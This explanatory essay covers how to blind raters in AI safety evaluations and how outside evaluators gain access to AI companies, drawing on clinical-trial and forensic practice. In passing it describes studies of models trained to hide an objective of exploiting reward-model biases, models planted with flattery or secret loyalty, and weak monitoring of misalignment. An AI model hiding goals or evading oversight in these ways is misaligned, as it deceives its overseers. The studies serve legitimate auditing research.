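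The total is 114 hours, compared with 40 for a single unblinded reading. Most of the extra time goes to second labels, which an unblinded test also needs. Hiding the version adds about ten hours, plus the key-holder's time. Random codes and shuffling take almost no time, so even a developer with no budget for second labels can use them.

### How clinical trials keep assessors blind

Whether a trial blinds its assessors depends a lot on who they are. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials from four leading journals in which some patients or staff knew who was getting which treatment. Only 26% reported that the outcome assessors were blind, and about half did not report whether they were. The share reporting blind assessment was 71% when the assessor had no other role in the trial, 24% when it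 was a doctor or carer, and 5% when patients assessed themselves.

The lack of blinding in some clinical trials is partly unavoidable, since a patient who has had physiotherapy knows it. But independent assessors were no more common in these trials than in double-blind trials, which had less need of them. Kahan and colleagues suggest sending photographs or recordings to an outside committee. AI developers can do this easily because transcripts already record the AI's behaviour.

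Psychological treatments pose a harder problem, because patients talk to their assessors and may mention something they learned in therapy. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 trials from leading psychiatry journals. Researchers reported blinding the assessors in 44 of these trials but explained how in only 27. Eleven of the 27 reports described a single type of precaution, most often reminding patients not to discuss their treatment. Two described all six types that O'Keeffe identified.

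Many of the precautions deal with what assessors might see or hear around the office. Some teams kept therapists and assessors in different buildings, gave them separate databases, or asked assessors to leave meetings before anyone discussed treatment. One team was careful with room bookings, because an assessor who sees a patient arrive for therapy knows that the patient isn't on the waiting list. When an assessor did find out a patient's treatment, another took over. Two teams recorded the assessments so they could edit out any revealing remark and have someone else rate the rest.

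Raters of AI transcripts don't meet patients, but if they work for the developer, a colleague's message about how well the new version is doing or a shared dashboard of refusal rates could unblind them. The developer can keep raters out of those channels, ask them to report anything they learn, and give the affected transcripts to someone else. O'Keeffe's review shows which precautions trial teams describe but not which work best, and O'Keeffe calls for studies that compare them.

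### Preference data, red-teaming and expert panels

For preference data, the rater sees two answers side by side without model names, and software should randomly choose which goes on the left for each pair. If raters tend to pick the left-hand answer, a model that always appeared there would have an unfair advantage. Random placement gives each model this advantage about half the time. However, a rater who compares the same two models hundreds of times may learn to recognise their styles. Mixing in pairs from other models makes this harder but uses labels on those extra pairs.

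In red-teaming, the people who attack the model should not grade the results. They can still share what they know by describing their aim before they start, as Ganguli's crowdworkers did. The developer can also avoid telling attackers which version of the model they have, and assign versions at random so that the most skilled attackers don't all get the same one.

Graders who see only conversations in which an attacker reported success will expect harm in each one. The developer should therefore add attacks that the attackers thought had failed, along with ordinary, harmless conversations. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a similar method in forensic science, the evidence line-up, which can protect examiners from the same kind of expectation by having them find the right match among decoys. Adding these conversations takes more grading time, but it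 also lets graders catch attacks that succeeded without the attacker noticing.

The results of expert panels and staff surveys depend heavily on how the questions are worded. A more neutral version of Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 might be titled "AI in your work", ask for a percentage, and include questions about several unrelated abilities. If some answers need clarifying, the developer should ask everyone, or a random sample, the same follow-up questions.

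Evaluators can be kept unaware of a study's purpose even when they have to know which system they are rating. *Thyro-GenAI* describes a comparison of four medical chatbots that was not blinded, so that evaluators could experience the different interfaces. The evaluators were not told that the researchers had built one of the chatbots. This removes a reason to rate that chatbot generously out of politeness, but it doesn't remove any opinions evaluators already have of the better-known chatbots. It would work less well inside an AI company, where staff know that a release is near and can guess what a survey is for.

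This kind of concealment can conflict with informed consent, because raters may reasonably want to know whom their work benefits. Some would refuse to help a particular company or to train a model for military use. The developer can respect this without revealing the key. Before raters agree to take part, it can list the companies whose models may appear, describe how it will use the labels, warn of distressing content, and explain that it will withhold the versions and the hypothesis until the end. Raters who accept these terms have agreed to wait for some information, unlike the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment, who believed something false.

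### When raters need context

Some transcripts can't be judged without background information that can bias the rater. Forensic scientists handle a similar problem with a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the evidence from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint, and records its features and a level of confidence before seeing the suspect's print. The procedure limits later changes to this first analysis and requires the examiner to document them.

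An expanded version, LSU-E, covers other kinds of information. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, experts should receive only what is relevant to their task and should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a handwriting expert would study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. The research centre CSAFE has published *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) to help laboratories apply the method.

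The order of information matters because even necessary information can influence what people see. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) explains that an examiner who knows the suspect's print may reason backwards, searching the crime-scene print for features that fit it. Dror, who helped devise LSU-E, argues that willpower doesn't prevent this and that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. Dror also thinks experience doesn't protect against bias, because experts have stronger expectations.

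A red-team grader could also work in stages. For example, the grader first reads the conversation with the short story about a chemist's working day, which contains the one step an attacker was missing, and records "acceptable" with low confidence. The software then reveals the attacker's description of the aim, and the grader changes the label to "violation" and gives a reason. In a third stage, the grader might see a chemist's opinion on whether the step would work. The grader never learns which version wrote the story. The analyst keeps every label and can check whether context changed more verdicts for one version than for the other.

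Revealing context in stages takes longer, and graders may stick to their first label because they don't want to look inconsistent. The developer could test for this by giving some transcripts to other graders with all the permitted context from the start. The method also isn't practical everywhere. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on investigators, finds it unclear how they could use LSU-E in the field. Live red-teaming poses similar difficulties because attackers need to know what they are looking for. Saved transcripts are easier to handle, since software can reveal them in stages.

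A more basic objection is that context makes judgements more accurate, so withholding it does harm. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled forensic decisions mathematically. In his model, if irrelevant information, such as photographs of a murder victim, makes an examiner more willing to declare a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. The model can't show how often real examiners shift their standards this way.

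In AI evaluation, the objection has some force for individual labels. If the new version is safer, a rater who knows the version and leans towards "acceptable" in doubtful cases may well be right more often. But the test is meant to find out whether the new version is safer, and a rater who assumes that it is when deciding doubtful cases biases the result towards that conclusion. Raters should therefore get the context that the rubric refers to, such as the user's request or the attacker's aim, but never be told which version they are rating.

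### Testing investigators against a known answer

Ordinary safety tests rarely show whether the testers missed something. In 2025 Marks and colleagues addressed this with a "blind auditing game". One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, which did not know the objective, then investigated the model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

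Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. Four teams are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. But because the organisers knew the right answer, they could check whether the investigators' conclusions were correct, not just whether they agreed.

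*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which sent the model many varied prompts written by another AI model. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. Some tools that produced accurate evidence in separate tests did not help the agent. Researchers could discover this only because they already knew which behaviour each model had.

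Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, however, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. The agent could also make ten guesses and succeed if any was right. An investigator who sees sinister patterns everywhere could therefore score well, and Summerfield and colleagues suspect this fault in research on scheming. The benchmark could test for it by including some models with no planted behaviour and penalising wrong accusations.

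### What guidelines require

Medical journals moved away from the term "double-blind" because it was ambiguous. When asked what it meant, investigators gave 15 different definitions, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*. Under the 2010 edition of CONSORT, a widely used standard for reporting trials, authors should state who was blind, what was hidden from them, and how.

The closest equivalent for AI is CHART, a checklist for studies that evaluate chatbots' health advice. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how 531 people, including clinicians, researchers and journal editors, rated possible items before a panel of 48 settled on 12 items with 39 parts. One part is for authors to state whether evaluators knew which chatbot they were assessing.

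CHART requires studies to disclose whether raters were blinded, but a study with unblinded raters can still follow it fully. The accompanying explanation, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), says researchers "can consider" hiding the chatbot's identity, and its invented sample entry states that the authors were not blinded. It also suggests giving evaluators specially written better and worse answers to see whether they judge fairly, much like the planted transcripts in Houston's approach. CHART has no separate item on whether evaluators knew the hypothesis or one another's ratings.

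The International Network's July guide covers only automated evaluations, mainly of what models can do. It leaves out red-teaming, expert assessments and studies of how much a model helps people, where human judgement matters most. It includes an instruction to check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample, but no rule about what the human raters may know. An evaluator could follow the guide and still show its raters the model's name and the AI judge's verdict.

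In a few sentences, evaluators can disclose more than these documents call for. The developer in the example might report that six contractors labelled 600 transcripts, and that they knew which company had made the model but not which version wrote each reply, what result the company expected, or how other raters had voted. It could add that a member of the security team held the key until the labels were final, and that one rater learned the source of three transcripts, which another rater then relabelled.

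## How can one tell whether raters were really blind?

The developer in the previous example knows what it hid from its raters, but not what they worked out anyway. To find out, it can ask them to guess which version wrote each reply. These guesses are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a rater who guesses correctly may have recognised the model's style, or may only have thought the reply was good and guessed from that.

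### How recognisable models are

Removing a model's name leaves its habits of wording and layout in the text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 88.9% after the researchers stripped the punctuation and shuffled the words, and 73.1% when they kept only formatting such as headings and bullet points. When another AI model paraphrased the answers, accuracy was still 91.4%.

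Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Given four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But it could distinguish one of those models before and after its chat training 96.8% of the time. Two versions that a developer compares could therefore be anywhere from hard to easy to tell apart, depending on how much the new training changed the writing.

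Newer AI models can tell which company's model wrote a text without training on examples. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave five of these models stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models and asked who had written each one. The best three named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They cited cues such as spaces around dashes for Claude and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks for Gemini. They did much worse with other companies' models, and attributed nearly all texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude.

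They also almost never named the exact version. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because blinding can fail if a rater comparing two versions notices two kinds of reply and forms a view of which is newer, even without naming either version. A rater who pastes a transcript into a chatbot for help could also learn which company's model wrote it.

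Some people are good at spotting AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people whether a person or an AI model had written each of 300 articles. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong about one article. Four people with little such experience, who judged 60 of the articles, did about as well as chance. Yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, not far below the experienced group's 4.4 on the same articles. A rater's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether blinding has failed. Skill also varied within the experienced group. One member caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% when a newer OpenAI model had written them.

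The studies by Sun and Desai tested whether software could tell models apart, and Russell tested whether people could tell AI writing from human writing. None of these studies shows how well people can tell one model from another, so an evaluator has to measure this with its own raters.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, blinds raters on a very large scale. Visitors choose between two models' answers and see the models' names only after voting. The site combines these votes into a public ranking.

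Hiding the models' names until after the vote keeps a famous name from swaying a casual voter. But researchers have shown that voters can identify the models, and that people who do so deliberately could skew the rankings. Anyone can vote, including people with a stake in the result. A developer with six hired raters can ask them whether they recognised a model, but these voters don't record a guess before the names appear, so the votes alone can't show how often people recognised one.

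### Asking raters to guess

The usual method comes from clinical trials. For each transcript, the rater answers "new model", "old model" or "don't know". The evaluator then calculates an index for each model, which the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues introduced in 2004:

blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

An index of 1 means that every guess was right, and −1 that every guess was wrong. Right and wrong guesses cancel out at 0. Suppose raters give these answers for 100 transcripts from each model:

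| | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0.35 |
| Old model | 35 | 50 | 15 | −0.15 |

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give rough cut-offs of 0.2 or, less strictly, 0.3 in either direction. The new model's index falls outside both cut-offs, and the old model's falls within both. But the two indices should be read together, because raters who can't tell which model they are rating and simply prefer to answer "new" will be right about the new model as often as they are wrong about the old one. Their two indices would add up to 0.

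Here the indices add up to 0.20, which suggests that some information leaked. The raters also tended to guess "new", doing so in 110 of their 170 definite guesses. The evidence for a leak is weaker than the evidence for this tendency. With only 100 transcripts per model, the 95% confidence interval for the sum runs from about −0.04 to 0.44, so there may have been no leak.

Patients also tend to guess that they received the real treatment when they hope they did. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, cite an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients who had real acupuncture thought it was real, as did 36 of 45 who had a sham version. The guesses hardly depended on the treatment, yet Bang's index was 0.50 for the real acupuncture group and −0.60 for the sham group, which looks like a serious failure of blinding. *Between-group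 differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a chiropractic trial, calls this pattern "wishful thinking" and considers it compatible with successful blinding.

Petroff and colleagues would also drop the "don't know" option, because its use depends so much on how staff ask the question. At two sites of one heart trial, 29% and 72% of patients chose it. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* points out that some people may choose it out of caution, to appear balanced in their judgement. But without it, people who dislike guessing may skip the question.

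One solution is to allow "don't know" and then ask those who chose it for their best guess. A 1994 trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs did this. In the data that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reproduce, 124 of the 246 patients who then guessed were right. That is almost exactly half, so the patients who answered "don't know" in this trial seem to have been honest.

### Studies of AI that tested their blind

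Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also calculated the index for a 2023 trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a sonographer had made the first interpretation of a scan. The cardiologists gave about 3,500 answers, and the indices were 0.07 and 0.09. Both are well within the cut-offs, but their confidence intervals exclude 0. When the cardiologists made a definite guess, they were right 57% of the time. This looks like a real but small failure of blinding, which would probably have been undetectable with only a few hundred answers.

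Raters can confidently recognise a few sources even when the index is low. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) had two physicians grade lists of possible diagnoses for 76 emergency patients at three stages of their care. Two AI models and two other physicians had written the lists. According to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the team disguised the lists with software that cut every answer down to a ranked list of at most five diagnoses and spelled out the abbreviations. One of the researchers then compared 100 of the disguised lists with the originals and found that 99 had kept their meaning.

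One grader guessed the source correctly for 15.2% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. For the other grader, the figures were 3.1% and 94.4%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that blinding was successful, which is fair for the second grader. But the first grader guessed wrong for only about 1.2% of the lists. When this grader did name a source, the guess was right more than nine times out of ten, although half of the lists came from people and half from AI. The blinding index across all of this grader's answers is 0.14, which would pass the usual cut-offs. Both graders were also authors of the study, and "can't tell" was the answer that made its blinding look most successful.

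The graders probably recognised the source of too few lists to explain the main result. At the first stage, OpenAI's o1 listed the right diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients, and the better of the two physicians did so for 42. If the recognised lists were spread evenly, the first grader knew the source of about a dozen from each author at that stage. To explain the gap, bias would have had to change the first grader's verdict on many of these, and the second grader would have had to agree.

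One can also check whether raters who can identify the source give different ratings. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared answers from AI models and therapists. Raters' ability to tell them apart did not significantly predict their ratings, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

### When the guess comes from the answer itself

The main objection to these tests is that raters may infer the source from the quality of what they read. Suppose the old model breaks the rules in 20% of transcripts and the new one in 10%. The raters label every transcript correctly and can't recognise either model's style. They guess "old" whenever they see a violation and "new" otherwise. They are right about 90% of the new model's transcripts and 20% of the old model's, so the indices are 0.80 and −0.60. These add up to 0.20, as in the earlier example, even though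 nothing leaked, no label was biased, and the guesses reflect only a real improvement.

Bias can produce the same numbers. A rater may recognise the new model, pass a doubtful reply because of it, and then correctly guess "new". The data don't show whether the rater identified the model before or after judging the reply, because the guess matches the label either way.

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* says that guesses at the end of a trial about who received which treatment can't be reliably distinguished from hunches about whether the treatment worked. For this reason, the 2010 edition of the CONSORT reporting standard dropped earlier editions' request that researchers test whether blinding had worked. The same review adds that a belief about the treatment can cause bias even if it is unrelated to the truth.

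A study of an AI diagnostician called CaBot may illustrate both points. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) gave five physicians pairs of written case discussions, one by CaBot and one by a human expert, and asked which was which. The physicians classified 16 of 62 discussions correctly. If they couldn't tell the discussions apart, as Buckley and colleagues conclude, they should have been right about half the time. Because the discussions came in pairs, the result amounts to 8 right answers, 22 wrong ones and one "unsure". Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2% of the time.

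The blinding index for these answers is −0.45. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* calls scores of −0.2 or below "opposite guess". The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher, so they may have assumed that the better discussion was the human one. Or they may have had mistaken ideas about how AI writes, since the researchers had instructed CaBot to imitate the experts' style. Either way, they held a belief about the source that could have affected their ratings. Nahar and colleagues found that people overlooked more errors in text labelled "human", and CaBot may have benefited from the same leniency.

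A partial remedy in medicine, recommended by Petroff and colleagues, is to ask patients to guess their group soon after they join it, before the treatment has had time to work. The equivalent for a transcript would be to show raters only its opening and ask them to guess. Style appears early, since Sun's classifier was right about half the time from only the first word or word fragment. But in a safety test the opening often shows whether the model refused, which is part of what raters are judging.

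It is usually better to have raters guess the source of separate items after they finish labelling. The developer can use replies to ordinary requests, such as recipes or travel plans, that both versions handle equally well, so that a correct guess can't come from a difference in safety. Waiting until the end also avoids drawing raters' attention to the source while they label. Clinical trials can't run a neutral test like this, because a patient can't take a neutral dose of the drug. However, raters may recognise a model by how it refuses but not by its recipes, so failing to identify it on neutral items doesn't guarantee that the blind held on the others.

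The developer can also ask raters why they guessed a particular model. "It always puts spaces around its dashes" suggests a leak, while "it was the more careful answer" suggests that the rater inferred the model from the answer's quality. People don't always know why they made a guess, so the reasons they give are evidence but not proof.

### When the blind fails

If raters could tell the versions apart, their labels may still be usable, depending on how much this could have changed the result. In the earlier example of two equally safe models, raters who knew the source made the new one look 4.2 percentage points better. If every rater knew the source of every transcript, the two blinding indices would add up to 2. A sum of 0.20 is a tenth of that, so if a guess sways a rater as much as knowledge would, the expected bias is about 0.4 points, or about 0.9 at the top of the confidence interval.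 That is too small to explain an observed improvement of 5 points, but it could explain most of a 1-point improvement.

The habit of guessing "new" has little effect on this calculation because it makes raters lenient towards both versions, though it can make both violation rates too low. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues similarly note that bias is often negligible when beliefs don't depend on the actual group. The 4.2 points are hypothetical, and a developer would have to measure its own figure by telling a random group of raters the true source.

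Discarding every transcript whose source a rater guessed correctly can create a new bias. If raters guess "new" when a reply is good, the discarded transcripts will include the new model's best replies and the old model's worst, and a real improvement will look smaller or disappear. It is safer for the developer to use the neutral items to find raters who recognise the models, and have other people relabel all of those raters' transcripts.

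If most raters recognise the models, the text itself has to change. Paraphrasing is unlikely to be enough, since it barely hindered Sun's classifier and made almost no difference to Russell's experienced readers. Reducing each reply to its content, as Brodeur's team did with the lists of diagnoses, removes much more of the style. This works for questions such as whether a reply contains the steps for making a weapon, but not for whether it was rude or misleading, which depends on the wording.

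Red-teamers who know the models well may be impossible to blind, because they can ask whatever they like. In *Forty Questions* (2026), a scorer identified all ten code-named models from their one-word answers. If red-teamers can't be blinded, the developer should describe them as unblinded. If nobody can rate the transcripts blind either, the developer should report the comparison as unblinded and publish the guesses about which model was which next to the result.

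## What can be done about interests that blinding cannot remove?

A developer can blind every rater and still choose the test requests, set the pass mark after seeing the scores, publish only the flattering results, and hire an evaluator it expects to be lenient. The conclusion can then favour the developer even if every label is fair. In the best experiment on this problem, changing how pollution auditors in India were chosen, paid and checked made their reports far more accurate. Outside evaluators of AI still work mostly on terms that the companies offer voluntarily, although those terms improved during 2026.

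### A skewed ranking built on blind votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed that developers could gain an advantage on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, by choosing which models entered the public ranking, even though its votes were blind. LMArena let some companies test several unreleased models and list only the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025.

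Testing many variants helps a developer even if they are all equally good, because every score includes some luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies finished 17 points apart, with four other models between them. If luck gave each score a standard deviation of 10 points, such a gap would be unremarkable. On average, the best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 20 points above its true level, while a single submission would get no bonus.

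LMArena also showed some companies' models to voters more often than others'. Singh estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. A developer with more data can learn more about what voters like and train its next model accordingly.

LMArena replied that it had published its testing policy in 2024, that any developer could submit models, and that the ranking listed only models the public could use. It argued that private testing helps developers find the version people like best, and that fresh votes after a release correct a lucky score. It also disputed the paper's simulation and some of its figures. Fresh votes work well against luck, as long as they outweigh the old ones. They help less when the variants really differ, because a developer with 27 attempts is more likely to find one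 that appeals to voters, so the ranking partly measures how many attempts each developer made. LMArena could reasonably say the winner still deserves its place, because people do prefer it.

The version of Llama 4 that reached second place on LMArena was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and Meta had released a different one for download. The downloadable version ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said it had expected Meta to interpret its policy differently, and it changed the rules.

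Both sides of this dispute had interests of their own. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models competed in the ranking, and LMArena later began selling evaluations to AI developers. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting the number of private variants and forbidding developers to withdraw scores. If LMArena published every variant's score, readers could account for the number of attempts without trusting either side.

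### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a new system for two years on about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, while the rest stayed under the old one.

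The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- a separate team went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about the factories in the new one. The difference therefore came largely from the incentives rather than the honesty of particular auditors.

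The factories in the new system also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. The researchers measured pollution in a separate survey, so this result does not depend on the auditors' reports.

Because the new system changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or how much a central pool would achieve without either. It also concerned chimney emissions, which have a correct value that a second team can check, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether a transcript breaks a rule. Back-checks would suit AI evaluation best when the second evaluator can relabel the same transcripts or rerun the same test on the same model. Finally, a regulator could act against the factories, but an accurate report on an AI model may change little if nobody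 has the power to act on it.

### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure is an easier remedy, because evaluators with a conflict of interest can carry on as before and only have to tell readers about it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, estimated its value, and earned more for closer estimates. An adviser who had examined the jar up close gave them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

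Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from a high estimate suggested about $20 when the estimator didn't know of the conflict, and about $24 when the estimator did. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little, so they were less accurate than those who weren't told. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or may have felt that estimators who had been warned could look after themselves. In 2011, the same researchers found a similar pattern with advice on house prices.

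The advisers in these experiments were strangers with no reputation to protect, and the estimators could not ask for a second opinion. An AI evaluator publishes many reports, and some of its readers are experts. Disclosure should therefore do less harm in AI evaluation, and more good if readers can act on it, for example by commissioning another evaluator. Even so, the experiments are a reason not to assume that declaring a conflict resolves it.

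Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. They proposed "audit cards", short standard statements that cover these points along with the evaluation's scope, methods, process integrity and any later review.

### On whose terms outsiders work

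METR, a nonprofit, examined Anthropic's staff survey under a nondisclosure agreement. According to METR, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review and veto its publication, but did neither. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and compared the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside banks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't block their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one pilot in detail.

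| | METR's review for Anthropic, spring 2026 | METR staff inside Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Transluce staff inside OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Donations fund METR | No fee, but free use of models, equipment and workspace | No fee, but free computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | A private supplement and correspondence with staff | Close to an employee's | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
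| What the company can redact | Sensitive information | Any non-public information, in METR's November review | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Company veto over publication | Yes, unused | No | No general veto, but no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether redactions occurred | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | Which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions |

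OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends. OpenAI may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but the right to reject people gives it some influence over who judges.

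*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a longer pilot that places a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team dropped a test after a bad result, but OpenAI won't confirm this and no record turns up, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the company.

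Goodfire's pilot is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their training. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot resembles contract work, and he cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A firm has a conflict of interest if its client might one day buy it, even if it charges the client nothing.

METR and Transluce take no fee, but they still depend on the companies because they can evaluate little without access. Transluce hopes to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the two sides haven't settled the details. A harsh first report could make that negotiation harder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, depended less on any one company because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. But each company could approve what the report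 disclosed of its non-public information.

### Redaction after the veto

A company that cannot veto a report can still keep readers from checking it by redacting the evidence. On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

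Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

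The reason may be good, since details of how to speed up AI research would be dangerous as well as valuable. But readers must then trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second team could repeat the measurement. OpenAI's terms for Transluce offer a partial solution, because an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. A second outside evaluator, or a regulator with secure facilities, would be a stronger check.

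Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on private judgement at this stage. The science of whether an AI system might escape human control is young and has no settled methods of measurement, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. A financial auditor can apply well-known accounting rules, but an AI evaluator has to decide what would count as good evidence, and outsiders can't improve or dispute that decision if they never see it.

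### What a reader of private evidence can add

Private access can still reveal things that a public report leaves out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report. The older terms still applied, so Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

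Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. From examples that the public version left out, they concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

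Someone who read only the public version could have agreed with the conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters for the next model, because risk that is low due to limited ability will rise as ability grows, whereas good safeguards might last longer. METR also needed private material to find the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

The same reviews show the limits of only reading the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues judged evidence that Anthropic had selected and written up, and they ran no tests of their own for the review. An outsider can notice a weak argument or an example that contradicts the summary, but not an incident that the write-up omits. This is one reason for placing evaluators inside the company, where they can look for evidence themselves.

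### What insiders do better

A developer's own staff know which tests the model has already seen in training, which monitor broke last month, and which odd result turned out to be a bug. They can also act quickly, and the staff who decide on a release can't wait for an outside review each time they need an answer. METR began its spring review on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May, months after the public had started using Claude Opus 4.6. The review didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

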